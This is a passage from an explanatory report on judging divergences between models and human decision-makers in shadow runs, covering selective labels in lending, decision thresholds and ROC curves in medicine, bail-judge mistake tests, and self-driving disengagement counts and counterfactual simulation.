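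More sophisticated statistical methods still need assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only ranges when the decision-maker saw information that the algorithm lacked. It gives a single figure only by assuming that labels are missing at random and that every type of case has some chance of a recorded outcome. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) addresses cases where the people a model will serve also differ from those in the data. A lender would face both problems if it ran its comparison on existing customers and then used the model in a new market.

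### Approving some applicants at random

A lender can also lend to some of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and see whether they repay. If it chooses them by lottery, their outcomes represent those of the whole refused group, including the effect of any risk that only the underwriter could see. This is a simpler way to account for hidden information than any of the other methods.

In the example, the lender might approve 40 of the 100 applicants whom only the model would have approved. If 4 of the 40 default, the estimated default rate is 10%, which would put *x* at 10 and the model ahead. But the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 24%, which easily includes the break-even rate of 15%. If the default rate stayed at 10%, the lender would need around 200 random approvals to bring the upper end down to 15%. This group has only 100 people, so the run would have to continue for longer.

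A lender with a small budget should start by sampling from the 100, because the 300 applicants whom both sides refused have no bearing on which side has the lower default rate. It would need to sample some of the 300 as well to learn how many good borrowers both sides turn away. This is the lending version of reviewing agreements as well as divergences. The lender may also give some applicants a higher chance of selection than others, as long as it records those chances and weights the results accordingly.

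The lottery's result has to be final. If underwriters can veto the few applications that worry them most, their private knowledge affects the sample again and the estimated default rate will be too low. The loans should also have the terms the model would have offered. Very small loans would limit the lender's losses, but people who can repay $200 can't necessarily repay $5,000.

Random lending can be expensive. Monedo normally accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If its random sample was typical, about 73% to 84% of loans to the applicants it refused would have gone bad. The 1,967 random loans included roughly 1,300 bad ones, about 530 more than the same number of ordinary loans would have produced. Random lending can also harm borrowers, since defaulting on a loan may leave someone worse off than being refused one. But by the same estimate, about one refused applicant in five would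 have repaid, which Monedo could not have learned from its ordinary loans.

In some fields, decision-makers can't randomly accept people they would normally refuse. A judge can't release dangerous defendants at random to test a model. A hospital may be able to give a harmless blood test to a random sample of patients whom doctors would not have tested, but an invasive test would be harder to justify.

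### Experiments and overrides in lending

Lenders can also randomise who makes the decision. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied a large US car-loan company that introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and sent each application to either the machine or a human underwriter, with equal probability. The machine's decisions took effect, so this was not a shadow run. But it provides the best available evidence on what a shadow run in lending tries to predict, because the machine and the underwriters decided on comparable applicants and the company saw how the loans each approved turned out.

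About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the human loans, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points (6.8%) lower. Both performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As risk and complexity increased, the human loans did much worse, while the machine's results stayed fairly stable.

Some of the difference came from incentives. The company required an exception and a higher interest rate for risky borrowers whose loans exceeded 125% of the car's value. Jansen and colleagues found that human underwriters, who competed with other lenders for business, favoured risky borrowers just below that limit and charged them less. After three years, the machine's loans in this narrow group had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the human underwriters' loans. The underwriters may have known the risk and wanted to close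 the deal, but an analyst who saw only where they and the machine disagreed might have blamed poor judgement of risk.

Even this experiment doesn't show how many good borrowers either side refused, because profit and default per loan cover only people who received loans. The machine also charged about 0.44 percentage points more interest, which probably affected who accepted its offers. A lender repeating the experiment should compare profit per application as well as profit per loan.

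More recent evidence comes from loan officers who see a model's recommendation and may override it. This is assisted use, so it can't show what the officers would have decided alone. But it does help answer whether people know something the model doesn't, which is the most important question for selective labels.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 loans that a Chinese small-business lender approved in 2024. The lender's AI processes over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. Officers overrode the AI's recommendation to refuse in 61% of the loans in the sample.

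On average, the officers' loans earned 13,153 yuan each, and the researchers estimated that the AI's recommendations would have earned 12,109. The AI's figure depends on strong assumptions about what would have happened. The calculation gives the AI the same default rate as the officers. Where the AI would have refused an applicant, the calculation assumes that the lender would have lent the money to someone else at the average interest rate, but with the original borrower's repayment record. The estimate therefore leaves out the losses the AI would have avoided by refusing people who later failed to pay, and avoiding those losses is the main reason to refuse anyone.

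The officers also approved credit lines that were 27% larger on average, and the researchers found that loan size explained most of the gap in profit. The researchers repeated the analysis with loans that were unlikely to default and reached similar conclusions about when officers help. But the officers' average lead in profit of about 1,000 yuan is weak evidence that they judged risk better than the AI.

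The comparisons between officers' decisions are more informative because errors in the AI's estimated profit are less likely to explain the differences. Officers had to write down the additional information behind each decision. They added more value when their notes mentioned that the borrower's family would help with repayment, or explained a lawsuit or an odd pattern in the accounts. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and when the borrower also owed money to other lenders.

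So the officers did have informative private knowledge, but favouritism and pressure to approve loans also affected their decisions. An analyst therefore can't assume that an underwriter who saw more than the model also decided better. The effects were fairly small. Notes about family support were associated with a gain of about 0.5% of the loan amount, and a shared home town with a loss of about 1%.

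Two field experiments also suggest that human knowledge can help. In Costello, Down and Mehta's *Machine + Man* (2019), half the lenders could use a slider to adjust a machine-generated credit score. According to Chen and colleagues, the lenders with more discretion reduced their credit risk further, especially for private companies without social media accounts, where a model would have had less information. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes an experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations.

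If underwriters often know something useful, a shadow run that assumes labels are missing at random will tend to make the model look better than it is. The Chinese lender would have been a promising place to test this with contraction, because it assigns applications to its officers at random. But Chen and colleagues had no data on refused applicants. The company told them that privacy law doesn't allow it to keep those files. Without the files, an analyst can't rank everyone who applied, calculate a bound, or tell how often the officers refused someone the AI would have approved. A lender planning a shadow run should find out, before the first application arrives, how long it may keep refused applicants' data. If that isn't long enough, it can at least ask whether the law permits anonymous records of the model's score and the underwriter's decision.

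## Separating mistakes from disagreements about values

Even complete outcome data would leave some divergences unsettled. Suppose a doctor treats ten patients because one of them probably has a dangerous infection, and a model would have treated none. Follow-up shows that only one was infected. The doctor gave nine unnecessary treatments, and the model would have missed one infection. We can't determine from the outcomes which is worse, because that depends on how bad a missed infection is compared with an unnecessary treatment.

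### How costs set the decision threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a patient is ill. Treating does harm if the patient is well, and we can call the cost of this false alarm *F*. Not treating does harm if the patient is ill, and we can call the cost of this miss *M*. Both costs are relative to having made the right decision for that patient, so *M* includes only harm that treatment would have prevented. The expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F* for treating and *pM* for not treating. Treating is therefore better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

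*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, and it depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. The formula can also be used to infer this ratio from a known threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

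Suppose a doctor uses a threshold of 5%, a model uses 20%, and their risk estimates are identical. They agree on every patient except those between 5% and 20%, where they always disagree in the same direction, even though neither has misjudged anyone's risk. Suppose also that of 1,000 patients in this range, 100 turn out to be ill.

| | Doctor treats all 1,000 | Model treats none |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary treatments | 900 | 0 |
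| Missed illnesses | 0 | 100 |
| Total cost if a miss counts 19 times a false alarm | 900 | 1,900 |
| Total cost if a miss counts 4 times a false alarm | 900 | 400 |

The doctor and the model each did better when judged by their own weights. They tie if a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, and the doctor does better if it counts for more. Simply counting correct decisions would favor the model, which was right about 900 patients while the doctor was right about 100, but that count treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which neither set of weights does.

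Some standard measures of accuracy don't account for how much worse one kind of mistake is than another. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) compares two tests for a condition that 20% of patients have. In 1,000 patients, the first test catches 190 of the 200 who are ill and wrongly flags 400 others. The second catches 100 and wrongly flags 40. The second test gets the better Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, even if the condition is fatal when missed and easy to cure when caught.

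They recommend net benefit instead:

net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

where *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the threshold. At a threshold of 5%, the first test has a net benefit of 0.169 and the second 0.098. At 20% both have exactly 0.090, and above that the second test is better. An analyst with outcomes for every case can do the same for a model and a doctor, once at each side's threshold. If the same side wins both times, the dispute about costs doesn't affect which of them did better.

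If a model logs its scores, the analyst can set its cut-off to match the doctor's threshold, say 5%, and see how many divergences disappear. This requires knowing the doctor's threshold, which a yes-or-no decision doesn't reveal. A doctor who treats a patient may have estimated a 10% risk and used a threshold of 5%, or estimated 30% and used 20%.

### Reading skill and thresholds from an ROC curve

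An analyst can learn more from many decisions than from one. For each decider, the analyst calculates the true positive rate (the share of ill patients it would treat) and the false positive rate (the share of healthy patients it would treat). A receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, plots the first against the second for every possible cut-off. The AUROC used in the evaluations of sepsis models is the area under this curve. Lowering the cut-off moves the decider up and to the right along the curve, because it catches more ill patients but also causes more false alarms.

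A model's logged scores can be used to plot an ROC curve, with a point for each cut-off, while a doctor's decisions provide only one point. If the doctor's point lies on the curve, the model would have the same error rates at some cut-off, so different thresholds could account for the gap between them. If the point lies below the curve, the model could catch as many ill patients as the doctor with fewer false alarms, which suggests that it is better at telling ill patients from healthy ones. A point above the curve suggests that the doctor is better at this, perhaps because of something the doctor saw at the bedside.

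Two points on one curve can look very different. Assel and colleagues compared a test that has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 50% with one that has rates of 50% and 5%. These could easily be the same test with two cut-offs.

Each doctor should be plotted separately, because averaging doctors with different thresholds can make them look less skilled than they are. Suppose half the doctors in a department work at the first of those points and half at the second. On average, they have a true positive rate of 72.5% and a false positive rate of 27.5%. If the scores of ill and healthy patients follow bell curves of the same width, a single decider of the same skill would catch about 85% of ill patients at that false positive rate. An analyst who plotted only the average would wrongly conclude that the doctors were less skilled than a model with the same ROC curve.

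Two decision-makers on the same curve can still make mistakes on different patients. If they still disagree on many patients after the analyst has matched their thresholds, different thresholds can't explain those disagreements.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and also miss more

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) tested whether professionals who decide similar cases differently differ only in their preferences, as researchers have often assumed. It used chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration, with a main sample of about 4.7 million cases and 3,199 radiologists. Whoever was on call usually read the next X-ray, so radiologists at the same place and time had broadly comparable patients.

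In the study, a radiologist's diagnosis rate is the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia. The miss rate is the share who had pneumonia but were sent away without a diagnosis, which the researchers measured by whether patients came back with it within ten days. Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise their chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving them from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a miss from 0.2% to 1.8%.

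Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. The relationship was even stronger at the 44 sites where the researchers found no sign that some radiologists had older patients than others. If radiologists differed only in caution, they would all be on the same ROC curve, and those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. So they must differ in skill, and the less skilled ones must tend to diagnose more.

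Less skilled radiologists have a sensible reason to diagnose pneumonia more often. Chan and colleagues estimate that the average radiologist treats a missed case as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, which corresponds to diagnosing pneumonia when its probability is above about 13%. A radiologist who reads X-rays less accurately is less able to rule out pneumonia confidently, so more patients stay above that threshold. That radiologist therefore makes more diagnoses than a more skilled colleague with the same values.

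The estimated values didn't vary much. The cost ratio ranged from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th, which correspond to thresholds of roughly 15% and 11%. Differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes. These figures depend on assumptions about the shape of the ROC curves, and on patients returning to a veterans' facility if they got worse. The finding that radiologists who diagnose more also miss more doesn't depend on the assumed shape.

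A shadow comparison could easily lead to the same confusion. Suppose a model flags 12% of X-rays and the radiologists flag 9%. The model may flag more because it is more cautious or because it reads the images less accurately. If people assume it is more cautious and raise its cut-off until the rates match, a less accurate model will miss more pneumonia. Chan and colleagues found that forcing radiologists towards the same diagnosis rate could likewise make patients worse off, while improving their accuracy could bring much larger gains.

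One simple check needs no estimate of anyone's values. If two radiologists have comparable patients and one has both a higher diagnosis rate and a higher miss rate, that one is less skilled. The check works even though nobody can usually tell, after a course of antibiotics, whether the patient had pneumonia. It is harder to use on a shadow model because some of the patients the model would have missed received antibiotics after the radiologist diagnosed them, so those misses usually can't be confirmed. This is known as the selective labels problem.

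### Could any set of values explain the decisions?

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) asks whether any preferences, combined with accurate beliefs about risk, could explain a person's decisions. If none could, the person is making systematic mistakes that a difference in values can't explain.

Without further assumptions, some preferences could always explain a judge's decisions. A judge who jails low-risk defendants and releases high-risk ones might care about some characteristic for its own sake, or might have learned something in the courtroom. Rambachan proves that a test for mistakes can work only if the analyst does two things. First, the analyst must specify which characteristics may affect the judge's preferences, and not only the judge's beliefs about risk. For example, the analyst might allow that a judge treats races differently out of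 prejudice, but assume that a record of missed hearings matters only as a sign of risk. Second, the analyst must limit how many jailed defendants could have failed to appear if released. In New York City, the near-random assignment of defendants to strict and lenient judges provides such a limit.

The analyst can then look for misrankings. Suppose that, among defendants of one race, a judge released some with long records of missed hearings, and 40% of them failed to appear. The same judge jailed defendants with short records, of whom at most 25% could have failed to appear. No risk threshold is consistent with both choices. Private information can't explain them either, because a judge who used it well would release people who were less risky on average than those jailed.

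Rambachan applies this test to New York judges from 2008 to 2013 and estimates that at least 20% made systematic mistakes about the risk that defendants would fail to appear in court. Their beliefs varied too little between predictably safe and predictably risky defendants, so the errors were concentrated at the two extremes. The other judges may also have made mistakes, because the test only detects errors that no permitted preferences could explain. A judge who made no mistakes could also fail the test by caring directly about something the analyst had assumed was only a sign of risk, although Rambachan tried several versions of that assumption.

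These results suggest that human error is easiest to establish in a shadow log at the extremes of the model's risk ratings. If an underwriter refuses applicants the model rates as extremely safe and approves others it rates as extremely risky, and the outcomes confirm the ratings, a difference in values becomes a less plausible explanation. For applicants rated near the middle, a small difference in thresholds or private information could explain the same disagreement.

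The bail results also show why it matters which divergences a team acts on. In Rambachan's simulations, replacing the judges' decisions only at the extremes where they made mistakes never did worse than the judges, and improved the worst-case result by up to 20%. Replacing all their decisions could worsen that result by up to 25%, depending on how one weighed missed hearings against time in jail.

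### Goals that are missing from the model's objective

Sometimes the human is pursuing a goal that nobody gave the model, and an analyst who overlooks that goal judges the human by only part of what the human was trying to achieve. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) calls this error "omitted payoff bias".

When judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, they are supposed to consider mainly the risk of flight and the danger to the public, so a model that predicts these covers most of the task. Sentencing also depends on how culpable the person was, whether they showed remorse and what society considers a just punishment. A model that predicts only reoffending might recommend a short sentence for an elderly murderer who is unlikely to kill again. A judge who gives a long sentence may agree with the model about the risk but think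 a just punishment should be longer.

Even in bail decisions, judges may care about more than missed hearings. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes. In their simulations, using the algorithm reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, as well as the share of jailed defendants who were African-American or Hispanic. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that such broad checks are not yet standard.

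A team can apply the same idea to a shadow run by scoring the model and the humans on every outcome operators say they care about, not just the one the model predicts. If a hospital's model predicts readmission and nurses keep some low-risk patients longer, the nurses may have been waiting until someone could help those patients at home. Their decisions would look like false alarms if the team scored only readmissions, but might look sensible if it also scored falls.

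Operators can also cite an unstated goal to excuse any bad decision. It's safer to ask them for their goals before they see the results, and check whether they pursued those goals in other cases. For example, a nurse who says she kept a patient in the hospital because he lacked help at home should also have kept similar patients when the model agreed with her.

### When incentives pull the operator away from the institution's goal

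A model can also follow the institution's objective more closely than the operator does. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a high-cost lender in Britain whose loan examiners could accept or refuse applicants but couldn't change the terms. The lender wanted long-run profit but evaluated examiners on whether borrowers defaulted in the short run.

Avoiding early defaults and earning long-run profit conflict as goals when a borrower has an irregular income, because someone who misses an early payment may still repay and borrow again. Immigrants and older applicants were more likely to default in the short run than other applicants with the same expected long-run profit, so an examiner trying to avoid early defaults would refuse too many of them.

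To see whether this happened, the researchers compared marginal applicants, whom a lenient examiner would accept and a strict one would refuse. If examiners were maximising long-run profit, marginal applicants from every group would be equally profitable. But marginal immigrants earned the lender £570 more than marginal native-born applicants, nearly four times as much. Marginal older applicants earned it £347 more than marginal younger ones, over twice as much. There was no such gap between men and women.

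The bias against immigrants and older applicants disappeared when it was measured using short-run default, the outcome that affected the examiners' own evaluations. The examiners' choices also closely resembled those of a statistical rule for minimising short-run default. These results are hard to explain by prejudice or false stereotypes. The examiners seem to have been good at minimising short-run default, which wasn't quite what the lender wanted.

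Dobbie and colleagues estimate that a model predicting long-run profit would have earned 61% more per marginal applicant and 21% more per applicant overall. The estimates assume that examiners rank applicants in a similar way and differ mainly in strictness. Chan and colleagues found that a similar assumption fails for radiologists, but loan examiners have less room to rank applicants differently because they work from a standard credit file and have little contact with applicants.

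If this lender ran the profit model in shadow mode, many of the model's disagreements with examiners would be over immigrants the examiners had refused. These refusals would count as human errors by the lender's objective. Changing how the lender evaluates examiners might fix them, but training examiners to predict default better wouldn't. A shadow model that had learned from short-run defaults would agree with the examiners about most of these applicants, which would make it harder to notice that both were pursuing something other than what the lender intended.

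### Whose values count

Calling the examiners' refusals errors assumes that the lender's long-run profit is the right standard. Applicants might disagree, since an expensive loan can be profitable for the lender and still leave the borrower worse off. Setting any threshold means choosing which harms to count, and to whom, though the choice isn't always deliberate. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that in criminal justice, an algorithm's developers sometimes set its risk thresholds alone, while elsewhere government agencies set them or share the decision. When developers set the threshold, a judge who diverges from the model may be disagreeing with them about how bad it is to jail someone unnecessarily.

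When a treatment mainly affects one person, there is a strong case for weighing the possible outcomes as that person would. One man might want a biopsy at a 5% risk of cancer and another only at 20%. If both have a 10% risk, a doctor who follows their wishes will order a biopsy only for the first, and a model with a fixed cut-off will disagree with the doctor about one of them. The log therefore needs to record what each patient wanted. A language model may be able to respond to such wishes, and the team can test this by rerunning a case with different preferences written into it. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) does this with two patient cases and 13 versions of what the patient values, and measures how much each version changes the advice.

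Lending affects more people than the lender, so the lender's preferences can't be the only standard. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) separate the policymaker's goals for society from the private goals of whoever designs an algorithm. A credit model can serve its designer's goals perfectly and still make decisions that the policymaker would reject.

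The law rules out some choices whatever the lender's costs. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating applicants worse because of characteristics such as race, sex or national origin. A lender can't justify a stricter cut-off for one race by pointing to its decision threshold. Disparate impact occurs when a rule applied to everyone has a much worse effect on a protected group, as the British lender's focus on short-run default had on immigrants. The law on disparate impact varies between countries and can change, so a lender needs current advice. The legal review should include applicants whom both the model and the underwriter refused, because a refusal can be unlawful even when they agree.

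Qualified people sometimes disagree about a decision even when they have the same facts and no conflicting incentives. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas with the help of a language model and had physicians review them. Each dilemma has two reasonable options that favour different values, such as respecting a patient's wishes or preventing harm. One dilemma is whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. When 25 US physicians answered, neither option got more than 70% of the votes in 24 of the 50 dilemmas.

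The researchers also gave each case to 12 language models, ten times per model. The median model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 82% of cases. The models were no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians. Chandak and colleagues then estimated how much weight each physician and model gave to four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice. Most of the models' priorities fell within the physicians' range.

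The estimates of priorities are approximate, because they depend on labels for which values each option promotes or violates. When other physicians relabelled the options, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time, though they seldom gave directly opposite labels. The consistency of the answers doesn't depend on the labels. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

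In a shadow log, a model like these would diverge from some doctors and agree with others on the same type of dilemma. No single divergence would show that its values were unreasonable. But 25 doctors now give their patients a mixture of answers, and if the model took over these decisions, nearly all the patients would get the same one. A hospital should decide whether it wants that answer as a policy, even if many of its own doctors would have given it.

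### A sequence for sorting the divergences

A team can take a random sample of divergences and work through the possible explanations in order, starting with the facts. The operator and the model (or an analyst rerunning it) should get the same information, including anything the operator learned by phone or at the bedside, but the operator shouldn't see the model's answer yet. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), radiologists performed better when given extra information about the patient, but not, on average, when shown an AI's predictions. If the divergence disappears once the operator and the model have the same information, the difference in information probably caused it.

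Next, each side gives a probability for the same event over the same period, such as "this patient will develop sepsis within 24 hours". The model's score may first need converting to a probability. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) discusses models whose developers build the harm of a miss into training. If training gives each case of pneumonia 99 times the weight of other cases, a perfectly trained model will give a patient with a 1% risk a score of 50%. An analyst who read that score as a probability would think the model had greatly overestimated the risk.

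Autor and colleagues also found that, in their chest X-ray test, this kind of training worked worse than training a model without the weights and adjusting its predictions for costs afterwards. The second method did better in every run, even when they judged both by the weighted costs. This is a good reason to keep probabilities and costs separate in the model as well as in the analysis.

The third step is to find out each side's threshold. Few people can say how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, but most can say at what risk they would act, as in the biopsy example. It helps to ask about invented patients before returning to the disputed one, so that the operator can't choose a threshold to justify the earlier decision. If a model has a fixed cut-off, the analyst can look it up. With a language model, the analyst can rerun a case with a stated risk of 2%, 5%, 10% and so on,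 and note where the recommendation changes. This is better than asking the model to describe its values because, as Chandak and colleagues point out, both models and physicians can make choices that don't match the values they profess.

Finally, both sides decide again, and the analyst checks whether each decision follows from that side's own probability and threshold. In every row below, the doctor still decides to treat and the model still decides not to.

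| Doctor's risk estimate and threshold | Model's risk estimate and threshold | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 12% and 5% | 12% and 20% | They disagree about values, and the hospital or the patient has to choose a threshold |
| 30% and 20% | 12% and 20% | They disagree about risk, and outcomes in similar cases may show who is right |
| 30% and 5% | 12% and 20% | If the true risk is near 12%, a value disagreement remains; if it is near 30%, both thresholds favour treatment |
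| 12% and 20% | 12% and 20% | The doctor's figures don't explain the decision, so the doctor may have slipped, followed an incentive or had another goal |

The third row shows why the hospital should check the probabilities before arguing about values. If the doctor is right about the risk, both sides would treat this patient and the difference in thresholds doesn't have to be resolved yet, but if the doctor is wrong, the hospital needs to settle the threshold. One patient's outcome can't show whether the risk was 12% or 30%. Among 100 similar patients, though, about 12 would be ill in one case and about 30 in the other, provided the treatment didn't hide who was ill.

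## What driving takeovers and parallel runs in cars show

An analyst can ask a doctor for a risk estimate and a threshold after a decision, but a safety driver in a self-driving test car may have only a second or two to decide whether to take the wheel. The record often shows little more than that the driver took over. Even so, campaigners and journalists have treated counts of these takeovers, called disengagements, as evidence of how well the software drives.

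In a disengagement, the software drives and the person overrules it, which is the reverse of a shadow run. Once the driver has braked, nobody can see whether the car would have stopped on its own, much as a lender can't see whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan.

Unlike a shadow log, a takeover log records only the moments when the safety driver took over. If the software passes too close to a cyclist while the driver is looking elsewhere, the log does not record it. The software may also have caused the trouble that led to a takeover, whereas in a shadow run a human drove the car into every situation.

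### Who takes over, and why

For years, California required companies to report who or what started each disengagement. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* lists four possibilities: the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger. The reasons for disengaging can differ widely among these four.

| Reason | Who usually starts it | What it reveals about the software |
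|---|---|---|
| System fault | The technology, or the driver after a warning | Something broke, though the software's driving decisions may have been sound |
| Precaution | The driver | The driver thought the risk too high, but the software might have coped |
| Discomfort | The driver or a passenger | The ride was unpleasant, but not necessarily unsafe |
| Company policy | The driver, following instructions | Very little, if the company wants a person to drive past every school, for example |
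| End of test | The driver | Nothing |

The regulation counted only cases in which the technology had detected a failure or safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. That clearly excludes the end of a test. A precautionary takeover may count, depending on whether the company thinks safety required it, so two companies could treat the same event differently.

A disengagement can also lead to an accident. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a Pony.ai test car that hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Its automated system had shut down less than 2.5 seconds earlier, because the software could treat a harmless rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location. In a simple count of disengagements, this shutdown would count the same as a driver taking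 over because the ride was jerky.

Suppose two firms each test their cars for 100,000 miles on similar roads.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 100 | 20 |
| Takeovers that prevented a contact | 2 | 5 |
| Share of takeovers that prevented a contact | 2% | 25% |

Firm B had one-fifth as many takeovers as Firm A, which makes it look better, but its drivers prevented 2.5 times as many contacts. Firm A's drivers may intervene earlier or for more reasons.

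There were few prevented contacts, though. If both firms' cars were equally likely to need a takeover to prevent contact, seven such events would still split five to two, or more unevenly, about 45% of the time. The gap between 100 and 20 takeovers is far too large to be chance, but it mostly reflects how readily people intervened.

The comparison should also include the contacts that drivers failed to prevent. If Firm A's cars had four such contacts and Firm B's had none, the totals would be six and five, and Firm B would no longer look worse. Counting only prevented contacts would make software look safer when an inattentive driver was supervising it.

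### Replaying the scene without the takeover

A company can only estimate which takeovers prevented a contact, using counterfactual simulation, which replays the scene as if the driver had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo does this.

1. The simulation starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. The driving software receives the recorded sensor data and continues for a few seconds.
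2. Analysts check whether the car's simulated path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user. If it doesn't, they count no contact.
3. If the paths overlap, they replace the other road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would have reacted, including a delay and limits on braking and swerving.
4. If the paths still meet, they estimate the severity from the object the car hit and the speed and angle of the impact.

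The third step is necessary because other people respond to what the car does. In one of the paper's examples, the software starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the car behind never slows. If the simulation let the software brake while the car behind kept to its recorded path, it could show a collision that a real driver would easily have avoided.

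For the published results, Waymo ran the software version that was on the car at the time of each takeover. A newer version would have made the results look better, because engineers had learned from those takeovers.

The data cover 6.1 million miles with safety drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 miles without them in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. The cars had 20 real contacts, and the simulations predicted contact in another 27 cases if the driver had not taken over. In two of the real contacts, the driver had taken over and the simulation predicted a worse impact without the takeover, so Schwall and colleagues counted those two as simulated. This gave 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts, none of which they expected to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

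Over 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation. If that share applies to the 2019 data, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one about every 230 miles. But Waymo counted every switch out of autonomous mode, and only a tiny fraction were related to safety.

The simulated collisions also differed in kind from the real ones. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Of the 29 simulated contacts, 23 were sideswipes or collisions at an angle, typically with a vehicle that was turning or crossing. Safety drivers can often avoid a car that pulls across their path, but they can do little about one that hits them from behind. A record of real crashes would therefore have left out most of the situations in which the software needed help, including the most severe one in the data.

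Schwall and colleagues found that nearly all the contacts involved a mistake or traffic violation by someone else, but the model could still have been wrong too. In four simulated cases, a car tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn with its signal on. The software would have turned and made contact, but the safety driver took over and avoided it. The other driver may have been at fault, but the human's decision was better if the objective is to avoid collisions.

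### How the result depends on the other driver

A small change in the assumed reaction of another driver can create or remove a collision. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour), 15 metres apart. The software in the front car brakes hard, and the driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay of *t* seconds. During that delay, the second car travels 15*t* metres before it begins to slow. It therefore hits the first car if

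15*t* > 15, or *t* > 1 second.

In a simulation, the cars don't collide if the driver reacts in 0.9 seconds, but they do if the driver takes 1.1 seconds. If 30% of drivers take longer than a second, the takeover prevented 0.3 collisions on average, but a model with a single fixed reaction will record either none or one. Waymo's published figures come from models with fixed reactions, which the company chose for transparency and simplicity. It calls such simulations "informative, but not definitive".

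One of Waymo's most severe simulated collisions depended on an assumption about how the other driver would react. Late at night, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane. In the simulation, the software brakes the Waymo car to a complete stop, and the other car hits it at 29 miles per hour. Analysts assumed the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. That may well be right, but an alert driver might have swerved and avoided the collision.

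An outside reviewer would therefore want to know how the number of contacts changes when simulated drivers react faster or slower. Waymo calibrated its models on real crashes and near-crashes, but the models are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily run this test.

Waymo now has more direct evidence from cars without a safety driver, because nobody in the car can take over to prevent a crash. Quartz (2026) reports that over more than 220 million miles, the company's robotaxis had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. The cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, so the result may not apply elsewhere. It also can't confirm the 2019 simulations, because the software has changed. But it is much stronger evidence of how the current system drives than any count of disengagements.

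### California's reports and their replacement

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required annual disengagement reports under rules dating from 2014. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) announced that test cars had covered over 9 million miles in the year to 30 November 2025. The reports left out simulation, testing in other states, commercial service under a deployment permit, and systems that need constant human supervision (those below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation).

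The DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies. According to the California State Assembly, 4.192 million of the miles had no driver in the car. A company that tests mostly without drivers has few safety drivers who could take over, so a low takeover count could partly reflect how it tests.

Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* still used the reports to argue that the cars needed human drivers. FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020) describes developers' complaints that the reports were not a relevant or accurate measure of technical progress. Publishing the counts may also have given companies a reason to discourage cautious takeovers, which would lower the counts but make tests more dangerous.

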